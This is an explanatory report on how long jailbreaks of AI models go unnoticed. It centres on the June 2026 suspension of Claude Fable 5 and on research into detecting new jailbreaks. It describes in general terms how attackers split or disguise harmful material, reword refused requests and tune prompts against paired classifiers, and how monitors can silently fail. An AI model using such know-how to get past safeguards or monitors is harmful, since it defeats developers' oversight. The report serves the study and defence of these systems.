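# How long a jailbreak is used before the AI developer notices

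## Jailbreaks and the safeguards of a deployed model

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce output that the developer's safeguards should prevent. The models are large language models, which run chatbots and coding assistants and generate text and computer code in reply to what a user types. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with a chemical weapon or with breaking into a company's network, and add further checks around them. An attacker gets past these safeguards through the wording and order of the requests, or by using software that feeds them to the model. The attacker uses the same text box or programming interface as every other customer and does not break into the developer's computers.

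How much harm a jailbreak can do depends on what the failed safeguard was meant to prevent. Kumari's *Explained* takes this point from Microsoft's definition of the term. Some tricks called jailbreaks are harmless. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does not try to stop users from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), because it publishes those instructions anyway.

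### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unblocks one or a few prohibited outputs, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) defines a universal jailbreak more strictly, as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out detailed, specific harmful information. The paper focuses on non-experts, who would need usable detail at each of the many steps in making a chemical weapon and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. A narrow jailbreak might answer one of their questions but not the next, whereas a universal one has roughly the same effect as removing the model's safeguards.

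In practice, jailbreaks vary in how universal they are. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a guarded model and offered up to $15,000 for a technique that would get it to answer ten prohibited questions. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The best attempt got six answers with a level of detail similar to the unguarded model's.

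The industry is trying to agree on a scale for rating jailbreaks. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft scale for those that affect cybersecurity. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a technique scores zero for scope if it works for one specific action or target and three if it works, without redesign, across at least two unrelated categories of attack. Scope is one of four components. Under the draft scale that Anthropic published in July 2026, reviewers may raise the rating of a narrow or unreliable technique when a single output is dangerous enough, such as a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.

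### Why developers do not promise perfect resistance

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities and unusually strict safeguards. In the launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company conceded that it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. Its stated aim was to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. Three days later, Anthropic suspended the model because of a US government order prompted by a reported jailbreak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that every provider's safeguards are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks and that someone will probably find universal ones in time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) repeated the point on 30 June.

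Test results support Anthropic's claim that no competitor could do better, though the company has an obvious interest in making it while arguing against the withdrawal of its product. Before launch, Anthropic paid for or invited a good deal of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model and report what they find. Its *System Card* (2026) describes the results. Within a few hours of access, testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a jailbreak that drew answers to single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, they had extended it to some tasks of several steps, but not to reliable completion of long ones. A public contest on an older model with similar safeguards drew about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work, and produced two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one. Anthropic expects its classifiers, the automated filters described below,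 to withstand "several days" of continuous attack by top experts, which is a strong result by the standards of the field.

Practical obstacles make perfect resistance to jailbreaks difficult, though they don't prove it impossible. People can phrase a request in endless ways, and a safeguard that learned from examples will eventually encounter a phrasing unlike any of them. Much of the prohibited material is also dual-use. A defender looking for flaws in her own company's code may type the same words as an attacker looking for flaws in someone else's. A developer can tighten the limits, but doing so blocks more innocent users.

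Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Fable 5. It set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only low-risk material. Anthropic calls this a safety margin. At launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. In Anthropic's view, every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June reached only this margin or requests of ambiguous intent. Outsiders may judge such cases differently. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers a hacker who claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its release, a claim Anthropic rejected.

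If every safeguard eventually fails, the better ones are those that cost more to break. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to find how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably.

### The layers a request passes through

Because any one safeguard can fail, developers stack several, an approach they call defence in depth. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that if one layer fails, the others should prevent the harm, limit it, or alert staff so they can step in. OpenAI is writing mostly about unsafe behaviour by the models themselves, but the same reasoning applies to misuse by customers. The layers differ greatly in what they can do about a jailbreak nobody has seen before.

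The first safeguard is access control, which determines who may use which model. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the general public and reserves Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, for vetted partners such as cybersecurity teams. Access controls do not examine what users write, so they cannot detect a jailbreak, whether new or old. They do reduce the number of people who can try one, which helps a lot with a restricted model but little with one that anybody can sign up for. They can also exempt some users from later safeguards. In its 2025 safeguards plan, Anthropic allowed some users access to models whose output its classifiers do not restrict.

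The next safeguard is the model's own training, in which the developer rewards it for declining harmful requests. This works well with ordinary requests. In Anthropic's tests across 16 policy areas and seven languages, Mythos 5 gave a harmless response to about 97% of single harmful prompts with no other safeguard running. Training works less well against jailbreaks. When Sharma and colleagues tried a collection of jailbreak attempts on a model without classifiers, it refused 14% of them. The two figures come from different models and subject matter, so the size of the gap means little, but its direction makes sense because people design jailbreaks to get past trained refusals.

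Sharma and colleagues addressed that weakness with two classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that label inputs or outputs as harmful or harmless, often while the main model is still answering. One checked the user's prompt. The other estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, updating its estimate after each token (a word or a piece of one) the model wrote. If the estimate crossed a threshold, the system cut the answer off. With both classifiers running, the refusal rate on the same collection of jailbreak attempts rose from 14% to over 95%.

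These attempts were "held out", meaning that the researchers had kept them away from the classifiers during training, so the result is evidence that a classifier can stop some jailbreaks it was not trained on. It can do so because it learns to recognise harmful content, which tends to look similar whatever trick produced it. The evidence is limited because the collection of attempts was fixed, and human attackers adapt. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that in further testing, attackers got through by splitting harmful material into innocent-looking pieces or by having the model disguise its answer.

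The successor system checks question and answer together, which makes a disguised answer easier to recognise. Checking every exchange this way would have increased computing by about 50%, so Anthropic first screens all traffic with a lighter test called a probe. The probe looks for patterns associated with harmful content in the numerical states that the model already computes while producing its answer. Only suspicious exchanges go to the more powerful classifier. The full system adds about 1% to computing. In a month of real traffic it refused 0.05% of harmless queries, and red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. Fable 5 uses the same two-stage design. When its system flags a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead, and the user receives a notice.

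Whatever gets past the classifiers reaches the user. The layers after that point can no longer prevent the output.

Offline monitoring is the analysis of stored conversations. Speed matters less than in live monitoring, so a developer can use slower, stronger tools. Anthropic, for example, uses more powerful classifiers offline than it runs live to identify jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. Offline monitoring can also connect events that look innocent individually, such as an attack spread over many requests. This requires keeping records. For Fable 5 and comparable models, Anthropic began to require that all traffic, including that of business customers, be kept for 30 days, and it gave new jailbreaks as one of its reasons. When a jailbreak is new, offline monitoring may show the developer that it worked, but only after the user has received the answer.

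The last layer of safeguards is the account ban. A ban stops one user, who may open another account, but the jailbreak still works for anyone else who knows it. A ban is also possible only after someone has noticed the misuse.

### How a developer repairs a safeguard

Only the trained refusals and the classifiers can stop an unknown jailbreak while someone is using it. When both miss it, the developer has to change something. Occasionally the fault is a software error that needs an ordinary repair. In the contest run by Sharma and colleagues, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team traced it to an error that had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged an answer.

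The crudest remedy for a true jailbreak is a filter that blocks text matching a known pattern. A developer can write one quickly, but an attacker can often get around it by changing the wording slightly.

A retrained or additional classifier is more robust. The method of Sharma and colleagues starts from a "constitution", a list of rules describing permitted and prohibited content in plain language. Staff revise the rules to cover the new threat. A language model without safety training then generates thousands of example questions and answers, both harmful and harmless. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples and wrap them in known jailbreak techniques, and the classifier is trained on the results. Anthropic built Fable 5's cyber classifiers in a similar way, starting from a set of prohibited exchanges and repeatedly adding new attacks generated by automated red-teamers.

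Anthropic did this for the jailbreak behind the June suspension, training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure does not measure how well the classifier blocks variations on the technique. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

The slowest remedy is to retrain the model so that it refuses what it previously allowed. Anthropic's system card gives an example of how much sooner a prompt can be changed, though it concerns an ordinary weakness rather than a jailbreak. Reviewers found that the new model gave overly specific guidance on taking illegal drugs. Anthropic changed the system prompt before release, which considerably reduced the problem in its consumer app, and deferred the correction in training to future models.

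A developer can change a classifier more quickly than a model. A classifier is smaller, so training it costs less. It also performs only one task, so the developer can test a new version by measuring how many attacks it misses and its false positive rate, the share of harmless conversations it wrongly flags. A retrained model may behave differently on any subject, so the developer has to test it again just as broadly; the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is more than 300 pages long. The classifier is also separate from the model, so the developer can replace it without changing the model. Anthropic notes that it updates its classifiers on a different schedule from its model releases.

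Anthropic's draft severity scale includes jailbreaks that exploit a fundamental capability of the model and will take a long time to patch. But patching is usually fast enough that some researchers propose relying on it as a defence. This approach, called rapid response, accepts that some jailbreaks will work and relies on finding and blocking them quickly.

A developer can make these repairs only once someone there knows that the technique works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, observe that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that the researchers who find jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Someone who finds a jailbreak in order to misuse it has good reason not to report it. An unreported jailbreak keeps working until the developer finds out some other way, and it is much harder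 to establish how long that usually takes than how long the repair takes afterwards.

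## What counts as first use and what counts as noticing

If a developer says it noticed a jailbreak after two weeks, that figure depends on which events it counted as first use and as noticing. Each could be any of several events, which can be weeks apart.

### Seven points in time

A jailbreak's history begins when someone finds the technique, which may happen on another company's model long before anyone tries it on the model in question. First use is the first time anyone outside the developer and its commissioned testers gets prohibited output with the technique. Discovery and first use happen together when a user finds the technique by accident during a conversation. First harmful use is the first time someone uses the output to cause harm or prepare to cause it, which may happen much later than first use or never.

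The signal is the first trace of the jailbreak to reach the developer, such as a conversation that offline monitoring flags or an unopened email. Recognition is when the developer learns that the technique works, normally because an employee has read the trace and confirmed the result. The developer then deploys a fix, which is a safeguard that blocks the technique. It may also act against people who have already used the jailbreak, for instance by closing their accounts. To find them, it needs to run a look-back search, which checks stored conversations for earlier uses of the jailbreak.

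Three durations follow from these moments. The discovery lag runs from first use to recognition, the fix time from recognition to the deployed fix, and the exposure window is the sum of the two:

discovery lag = (signal − first use) + (recognition − signal)

exposure window = discovery lag + fix time

The discovery lag has two parts, either of which can be long: the wait for any trace of the technique to reach the developer, and the time the developer then takes to understand it. Suppose someone first uses a technique on day 3 and someone else uses it to write ransomware on day 10. Monitoring flags a conversation on day 12, an analyst reads it and reproduces the result on day 19, and a new classifier goes live on day 21. The discovery lag, from first use to recognition, is 16 days, with 9 before the signal and 7 after it. The fix time is 2 days and the exposure window is 18 days.

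These moments can come in a different order. When commissioned testers find a jailbreak before release, the developer recognizes it before its first use, so there is no lag to measure. A routine classifier update can also end the exposure by blocking a technique that nobody at the company knew about.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Few jailbreaks have as many publicly known dates as the one that led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but even in that case, the dates most needed to calculate the discovery lag are missing.

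Anthropic released the model on Tuesday 9 June. Within days, a hacker known online as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have got around its restrictions and posted screenshots. Anthropic disputed this claim. Researchers at Amazon were testing the model in the same week. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers found a way past some of its safeguards and that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic". On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials on a call about another subject, and later that day with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

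On Friday 12 June, government officials called Anthropic at 1 pm Eastern Time and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a source close to the company told the news site Axios. A letter imposing export controls followed in the early evening, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026); Anthropic said it arrived at 5:21 pm. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 pm.

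The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

Anthropic's own chronology, published on 30 June, goes from the release to the directive without dating Amazon's finding. On 15 June, Kahn (2026) wrote in *‘Fix this code’* that it remained unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic. Three days later, Herrera and Nolan reported that the testing took place "last week" and that the notice was prompt, but they did not give the day. In October, Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), an article on the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, mentioned the June restrictions but did not date the discovery.

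Accounts also conflict on the dates they give. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, collected reports from the *Financial Times* and WIRED that place Jassy's contact with officials on the Friday, not the Thursday. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials spent nearly 24 hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the model, which is hard to reconcile with a demand that came without warning on Friday afternoon. If the *Journal* is right, Anthropic knew of the government's concern by about Thursday evening. This discrepancy of most of a day is large because the whole episode lasted less than four days.

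| Moment | Date for the technique Amazon reported |
|---|---|
| Someone finds the technique | Between 9 and 12 June, if Amazon found it first |
| First use | Between 9 and 12 June |
| First harmful use | No confirmed case |
| Signal | No later than 12 June |
| Recognition | No later than 12 June |
| Deployed fix | 1 July |
| Action against past users | No public report of any |

### What can be computed from these dates

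Anthropic noticed the jailbreak less than four days after its first use. Nobody can have used it against Fable 5 before the release on 9 June, and Anthropic had noticed it by the evening of 12 June, when the company said it had seen a demonstration of the technique and reviewed a report that it took to be the basis of the directive. Anthropic probably noticed earlier. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, says Anthropic sent her the researchers' paper and asked for her opinion, and her account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* implies that she had the paper before the directive arrived.

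The bound is tight only because the model was new. Nobody can use a jailbreak against a model for longer than the model has been available, so every jailbreak that comes to light in a model's first week has a short lag, however poor the developer's monitoring. The dates also don't show how soon Anthropic would have noticed without help. According to public accounts, the news came from Amazon, but it is unclear from them whether Anthropic's own systems had flagged anything first. Without a date for the signal, nobody outside the two companies can tell how much of the lag passed before the signal arrived and how much Anthropic spent understanding it.

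The fix time is 19 to 22 days, depending on whether recognition fell on 12 June or as early as 9 June. This figure is nearly useless as a measure of how fast Anthropic can repair a classifier. The new classifier existed before 1 July, because government researchers had tested it by the time the controls were lifted, and the relaunch date depended on the government as well as on the engineering.

The exposure window also lasted 19 to 22 days by the calendar, but customers could reach the model only for the first few. A measure of how much opportunity attackers had should count only the time when the model was available, which was less than four days. By that measure, withdrawing a model ends the exposure as surely as a fix does, though it disrupts everyone else far more.

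The dates are more certain than whether anyone used the technique to do harm. Anthropic said on 12 June that none of the jailbreaks disclosed to it had led to a harmful result, but an attacker would have had no reason to disclose one. Fortune (2026) relayed a report by the news site Semafor, based on unnamed sources, that the US government suspected a China-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. Semafor could not say what evidence the officials had. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) says instead that the suspicion was about access to Mythos. According to thezvi, The Verge later traced the suspicion to a brief incident some weeks earlier. If the group had used the jailbreak, that would have been the first harmful use and would perhaps have moved the date of first use earlier, though no earlier than 9 June.

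Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, so the records from launch day would have lasted until about 9 July, and a search in June could have covered all public use of the model up to then. Its post of 30 June does not mention such a search for Amazon's technique. In response to Pliny's claim, the company told SecurityWeek that a review of recent usage had found no sign of anyone getting past the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. Because that review was for harmful use, it would probably have passed over results like Amazon's, which Anthropic considers routine defensive work.

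### Whether a researcher's test is a first use

Under the definition above, first use includes tests by independent researchers but not tests by people the developer commissioned. Commissioned testers report what they find as part of the job. An outsider may report it, publish it, sell it or keep it, so there is a risk for as long as an outsider can use the technique without the developer knowing about it, even if that outsider means well.

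Amazon is hard to classify. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was one of the 12 launch partners in Project Glasswing, the programme that gave selected companies early access to Mythos. Reports differ on why it tested Fable 5. According to Financial Express, a source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. WIRED's source, quoted by thezvi, said that Amazon tests the model regularly because it runs on Amazon's software. Neither version makes Amazon a tester working for Anthropic, so its successful jailbreak counts as a use. If it did not count, the case would have no known first use, and Anthropic's lag would be zero or undefined.

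Someone interested mainly in damage may prefer to measure the lag from the first harmful use. This can only shorten the lag, and makes it zero or negative when the developer notices the jailbreak before any harm occurs. It also excludes cases with no confirmed harm, such as Fable 5, which would remove many cases in which a jailbreak was open to abuse but luck or a friendly finder prevented it. It is better to record both dates where both exist and measure the lag from first use.

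Accidental use is harder to deal with. Moussouris told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked the sort of questions ordinary defenders ask. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so at least one of them very probably received similar output on launch day without realising that a safeguard was supposed to stop it. If accidental uses count, first use very probably fell on 9 June. If only deliberate uses count, the earliest on public record is Amazon's, up to three days later. A user's intent is seldom clear from stored conversations, so a rule that ignores intent is easier to apply. But under that rule, any jailbreak that resembles an ordinary request will appear to have been in use almost from the day of release.

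### Whether a flag that nobody has read counts as noticing

A flagged conversation that nobody has read is a signal, and the discovery lag continues until someone recognises the jailbreak. If a flag counted as noticing, a developer could reduce its lag to zero by flagging every conversation. In the invented example above, the developer would report a lag of 9 days instead of 16, leaving out the week the flagged conversation sat in a queue.

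A developer has noticed a jailbreak only when somebody connects the harmful output with the technique that produced it. Reading the conversation may not be enough, because a reviewer may see a harmful answer and close the user's account without working out how the user obtained it. The next person to use the technique will then get the same answer.

The same rule applies to reports from outside. The developer's time to understand starts when an email arrives, and recognition comes when somebody has read it and checked the claim. A report too vague to reproduce may remain only a signal for weeks. The distinction also matters for the remedy, because better monitoring shortens the wait for a signal but doesn't get emails read sooner. Anthropic said it would set up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, which addresses the delay in reading reports.

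### When the finder and the developer disagree

Both of the June claims led to arguments over whether there had been a jailbreak at all. In response to Pliny's claim, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like bioweapons development or a sophisticated cyberattack. In its view, Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, the separate classifiers had remained in force, some of the posted answers had not come from Fable 5, and the rest contained general information that was already public. By that strict standard there was no jailbreak and so no first use, and the case doesn't belong in statistics on lag. Someone who regards the model's trained refusals as a safeguard in their own right would include it, with a very short lag because Pliny announced it publicly.

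People disagreed about whether Amazon's finding was a bypass at all, and about how serious it was. The researchers had given the models open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused one request about this code but complied with a differently worded one that served part of the same purpose. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris denies that this bypassed any guardrail and calls it the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders. Anthropic said on 30 June that the technique reached only the safety margin. It found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, rejected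 this argument. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that the guardrails separate a consumer product from a cyberweapon, so bypassing them is serious by definition.

Most of this is a dispute about severity, which doesn't have to be settled to date a jailbreak. The date depends on whether the technique produced output that the safeguards were set to block. By Anthropic's own description, Amazon's technique did, so the time to notice is counted from that use. How much harm the output could do should be recorded separately.

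Under this rule, every way of reaching the harmless material in Fable 5's wide safety margin counts as a jailbreak. A developer with looser safeguards would have a cleaner record because its users would have nothing to bypass there. Comparisons between companies therefore also need the severity column. Letting each developer decide which claims are real would still be worse, because the developer could then remove awkward cases from its own statistics.

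Disagreement over whether a jailbreak needs fixing can also shift the date of recognition. Sacks says that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he declined. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had dismissed the finding as isolated. If recognition means agreeing that a repair is needed, it came between 12 and 30 June, and the discovery lag could be as long as three weeks. If it means knowing that the technique works, the lag stays under four days and any delay from later reluctance counts as fix time. The exposure window is the same either way. The second meaning is more useful because it separates failing to find out from deciding not to act, which have different causes.

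### Variants and new models

After a developer fixes a jailbreak, attackers reword it. There are at least three ways to decide whether the reworded version is a new jailbreak. The strictest is to count every change of wording as new, but this produces thousands of jailbreaks, most with very short lags, and we learn little from them. Another is to group all versions that exploit the same weakness. This is closer to how an engineer would think about the problem, but someone has to judge what the weakness is. A more practical way is to count a version as new only if the deployed fix doesn't block it, because only then does the developer have something new to find.

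Counting a variant as a new jailbreak can make the developer look faster at noticing jailbreaks. Suppose attackers start using a technique on day 0, and the developer recognises it on day 10 and blocks it on day 12. On day 13 someone gets through with a variant, which the developer recognises on day 15. If jailbreaks are counted by fix, there are two, with lags of 10 and 2 days, for an average of 6. If they are counted by underlying weakness, there is one, with a lag of 10 days, and exposure resumed a day after the fix.

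The choice also matters for Fable 5. Moussouris argued in June that nobody can meaningfully fix the underlying behaviour, because a model that repairs code must first find what is wrong with it. If she is right, the exposure window for the underlying weakness is still open, even though the window for the reported technique closed on 1 July, apart from the remaining fraction of a per cent. A broad definition also tends to lengthen the lag measured by look-back searches, because a search that includes more variants is more likely to find an early one.

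An ordinary request on one model can be a jailbreak on a newer one with stricter safeguards. According to Moussouris, the Amazon researchers tried their requests on Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, Anthropic's older line of models, and only Fable 5 refused the first request. The time such a technique has been in use has to be counted from the new model's release, because before then there was no safeguard to get past.

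Many jailbreaks, however, may work on both a model and its successor. Suppose attackers start using one in January, the developer replaces the model in April without having noticed, and then notices in May. If the count restarts with each release, the lag for the new model is one month. The old model has no recognition date, so its case easily drops out of the record. If the count continues across releases, the lag is four months, which is how long the developer was actually unaware of the jailbreak. Restarting the count makes every lag shorter than the life of a model, and developers now replace models within months.

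The discovery lag should normally mean the time since the technique first worked on any of the developer's guarded models, which measures how long the developer was unaware of it. The time since a particular model's release measures how long that model was exposed. The two differ most when the developer already knows about a weakness and releases a model that still has it. Anthropic dismissed Pliny's claim, calling the approach a well-known and longstanding limitation of nearly all large language models. If the approach is counted as a jailbreak anyway, its discovery lag on Fable 5 was zero, and all of the exposure since 9 June is fix time.

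## Finding new jailbreaks in production traffic

Every use of a jailbreak on a hosted model passes through servers run by the developer or one of its cloud partners, so the evidence exists from the first use, mixed in with millions of ordinary conversations. Because the live classifiers do not block the jailbroken conversations, the developer needs another way to find them.

Anthropic relies on offline monitoring to find new jailbreaks. The monitors also estimate how often users get past the live classifiers and how often those classifiers block harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the safeguards around Claude Opus 4. The company's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) adds a plan to test the monitors on traffic from Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks. Anthropic knows these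 participants are attacking the model, and they report what worked, so it can count the successful jailbreaks its monitors missed. The monitors may do better on this traffic than elsewhere, because the participants all work on a set list of questions.

### Why detectors miss new jailbreaks

A classifier is trained on labelled examples until it gives harmful ones high scores and harmless ones low scores. It relies on whatever distinguished the two groups, which may be phrases that many known jailbreaks share. A jailbreak without those phrases can get a low score even if a person would see at once what it is for. Classifiers trained on harmful subject matter have the same weakness when a jailbreak disguises the subject. Statisticians call it distribution shift when the inputs a system receives in use stop resembling the ones it was trained on.

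*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) points out that a classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80% produces no error message, because nobody supplies the correct answers in live use. A periodic check may reveal the decline only after days or weeks. Leong also found another failure in monitors built on reasoning models, which generate hidden reasoning before they answer. With a limit of 16 tokens, three such models gave no valid score for any of 100 inputs, because the reasoning used up all the tokens. If the surrounding software records an empty reply as a default score, the monitor appears to be running normally even though it isn't checking anything.

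In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how fast a detector goes out of date. Privacy rules kept them from using a developer's real traffic, so they built a substitute covering February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The team took 76 techniques from it and drew ten prompts for each day. To imitate novices, they favoured the techniques with the most votes half the time. The other half, they favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. They added about 900 jailbreaks from online forums and prompt-sharing sites, and harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The data set has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts.

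A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

The obvious remedy is to retrain the detector regularly on recent prompts, but having people label those prompts is expensive at the scale of a commercial chatbot. Piet and colleagues tried having the detector label them instead. Each week, the current version labelled the new prompts as jailbreaks or harmless, and the team trained the next version on all the data so far, treating those labels as correct.

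Retraining the detector on its own labels cut the miss rate over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%, with the false positive rate held at 0.1%. Retraining it on the correct labels did no better. The method worked because the jailbreaks in the data changed slowly, so each week's new ones were similar enough to earlier ones for the detector to label them correctly and then learn from them.

The method needs enough human-labelled data to start with. When the researchers began with one week of it instead of a month, the self-trained detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 4.4% with monthly retraining. A detector retrained on correct labels missed 0.2% on either schedule.

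Sudden changes in jailbreaks are harder for self-training to handle than gradual ones. If the detector labels an entirely new kind of jailbreak as harmless, the next version trains on that wrong label. Even when self-training succeeds and the detector blocks a new jailbreak, the developer may never learn that the jailbreak exists, and so never look for the people who used it.

### Retesting suspicious prompts

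Piet and colleagues built a separate system, called active monitoring, to find jailbreaks unlike any in the training data. It tests whether the technique in a prompt is universal, without considering the prompt's wording.

The system first checks the model's answer with a moderation tool and drops the conversation if the answer is harmless. For the remaining conversations, a language model splits the prompt into the suspected jailbreak and its payload, the harmful request inside it. The researchers found this split to be right 95% of the time. The system then attaches the suspected jailbreak to ten other harmful questions, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small test model that normally refuses all ten questions. If the test model's answers now contain at least five kinds of harm, the system classifies the prompt as a jailbreak.

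This procedure distinguishes a jailbreak from an ordinary mistake. If the model only erred on one request, it should still refuse the other ten questions. A long prompt built around one topic may produce the same harmful answer whatever question the system inserts, but it fails the test because all ten answers show the same kind of harm.

At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers. The paper's introduction mistakenly gives 4.1% as the share caught. Active monitoring missed 18.5% of all attempts, including failed ones, which it was not designed to find. It did much better than the self-trained detector on prompts from AutoDAN and GCG, two programs that search automatically for text that breaks a model's safeguards. The data set contains no prompts from either program.

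| Detector | Missed, 2023 jailbreaks | Caught, AutoDAN | Caught, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 2.0% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 10% | 14% |
| Active monitoring | 4.1% | 51% | 79% |

The miss rates are at a false positive rate of 1%. The AutoDAN and GCG columns and the 4.1% figure include only prompts that led to a harmful answer.

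The two methods work well together. When the self-trained detector missed a jailbreak that had drawn a harmful answer, active monitoring caught it three-quarters of the time. An analyst could confirm these jailbreaks and add them to the detector's training data. Piet and colleagues expect that if active monitoring misses the first use of a popular jailbreak, it will catch another soon afterwards. That is plausible if the first miss was due to chance, such as a payload too mild to trigger the moderation tool, but less so if the system cannot separate that jailbreak from its payload, because it will probably fail on the next use too. This inability to separate the two caused most of the misses on AutoDAN and GCG prompts.

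Active monitoring also requires extra computation and can miss jailbreaks. The moderation tool wrongly flagged 1.14% of harmless answers in the researchers' tests. For a service with 10 million conversations a day, that would send about 114,000 harmless conversations to the retest and require more than a million extra answers. The moderation tool may also miss a disguised answer, which would then never be retested. The retest will usually miss a jailbreak written for only one request.

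All these results come from fairly easy conditions. The jailbreaks in the main data set are single-turn messages written by people, and the attackers do not know about the detector or try to get around it. About one prompt in six is a jailbreak, a far higher share than a developer is likely to see.

The data set also leaves out the period before a jailbreak becomes popular, which matters most for the discovery lag. Piet and colleagues dated each JailbreakChat technique to the day it had its most votes and discarded the earlier votes. A detector that recognises a jailbreak on its first day in this data may be recognising one that people had already used for weeks. The study therefore shows how well a detector keeps up with popular jailbreaks, but gives much less evidence of how soon it would catch one that only a few people know.

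### Comparing one classifier with another

A developer that runs separate classifiers on prompts and answers can look for conversations in which the two classifiers disagree. If the prompt scores as harmless but the answer scores as harmful, that suggests the prompt's wording hid what the user wanted. The reverse usually means the model refused a harmful request.

When a live output classifier flags an answer to a request that the input classifier let through, it normally blocks the answer, so these disagreements mainly reveal failed jailbreak attempts. Failed attempts are still useful to find, because someone developing a jailbreak is likely to fail many times before succeeding. To find successful attempts, the AI developer has to run a stronger output classifier offline and look for answers that it flags but the live one let through. Neither method works when a jailbreak disguises both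 the request and the answer, because then no classifier flags either one.

Leong tested a related idea, comparing two classifiers' scores for the same prompt. A program called GCG altered the prompts until one classifier rated them safe. A second classifier, which GCG had not targeted, flagged 37 of the 49 prompts that fooled the first. The best choice of second classifier flagged 46. GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose language model, flagged 41 of the 49 and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 1,000 harmless prompts.

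The comparison works because an attack tuned to one classifier may not fool another. An attacker who knows about both can tune the prompt to both. Leong simulated this with full access to the classifiers' internals and got 11 of 20 prompts past the pair. The samples are small, and the result is close to a worst case because outsiders rarely have such access to a commercial system. It still suggests that developers should keep the second classifier secret.

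### Grouping conversations

The methods so far judge each conversation separately, but some misuse becomes obvious only when an analyst compares many conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for this purpose.

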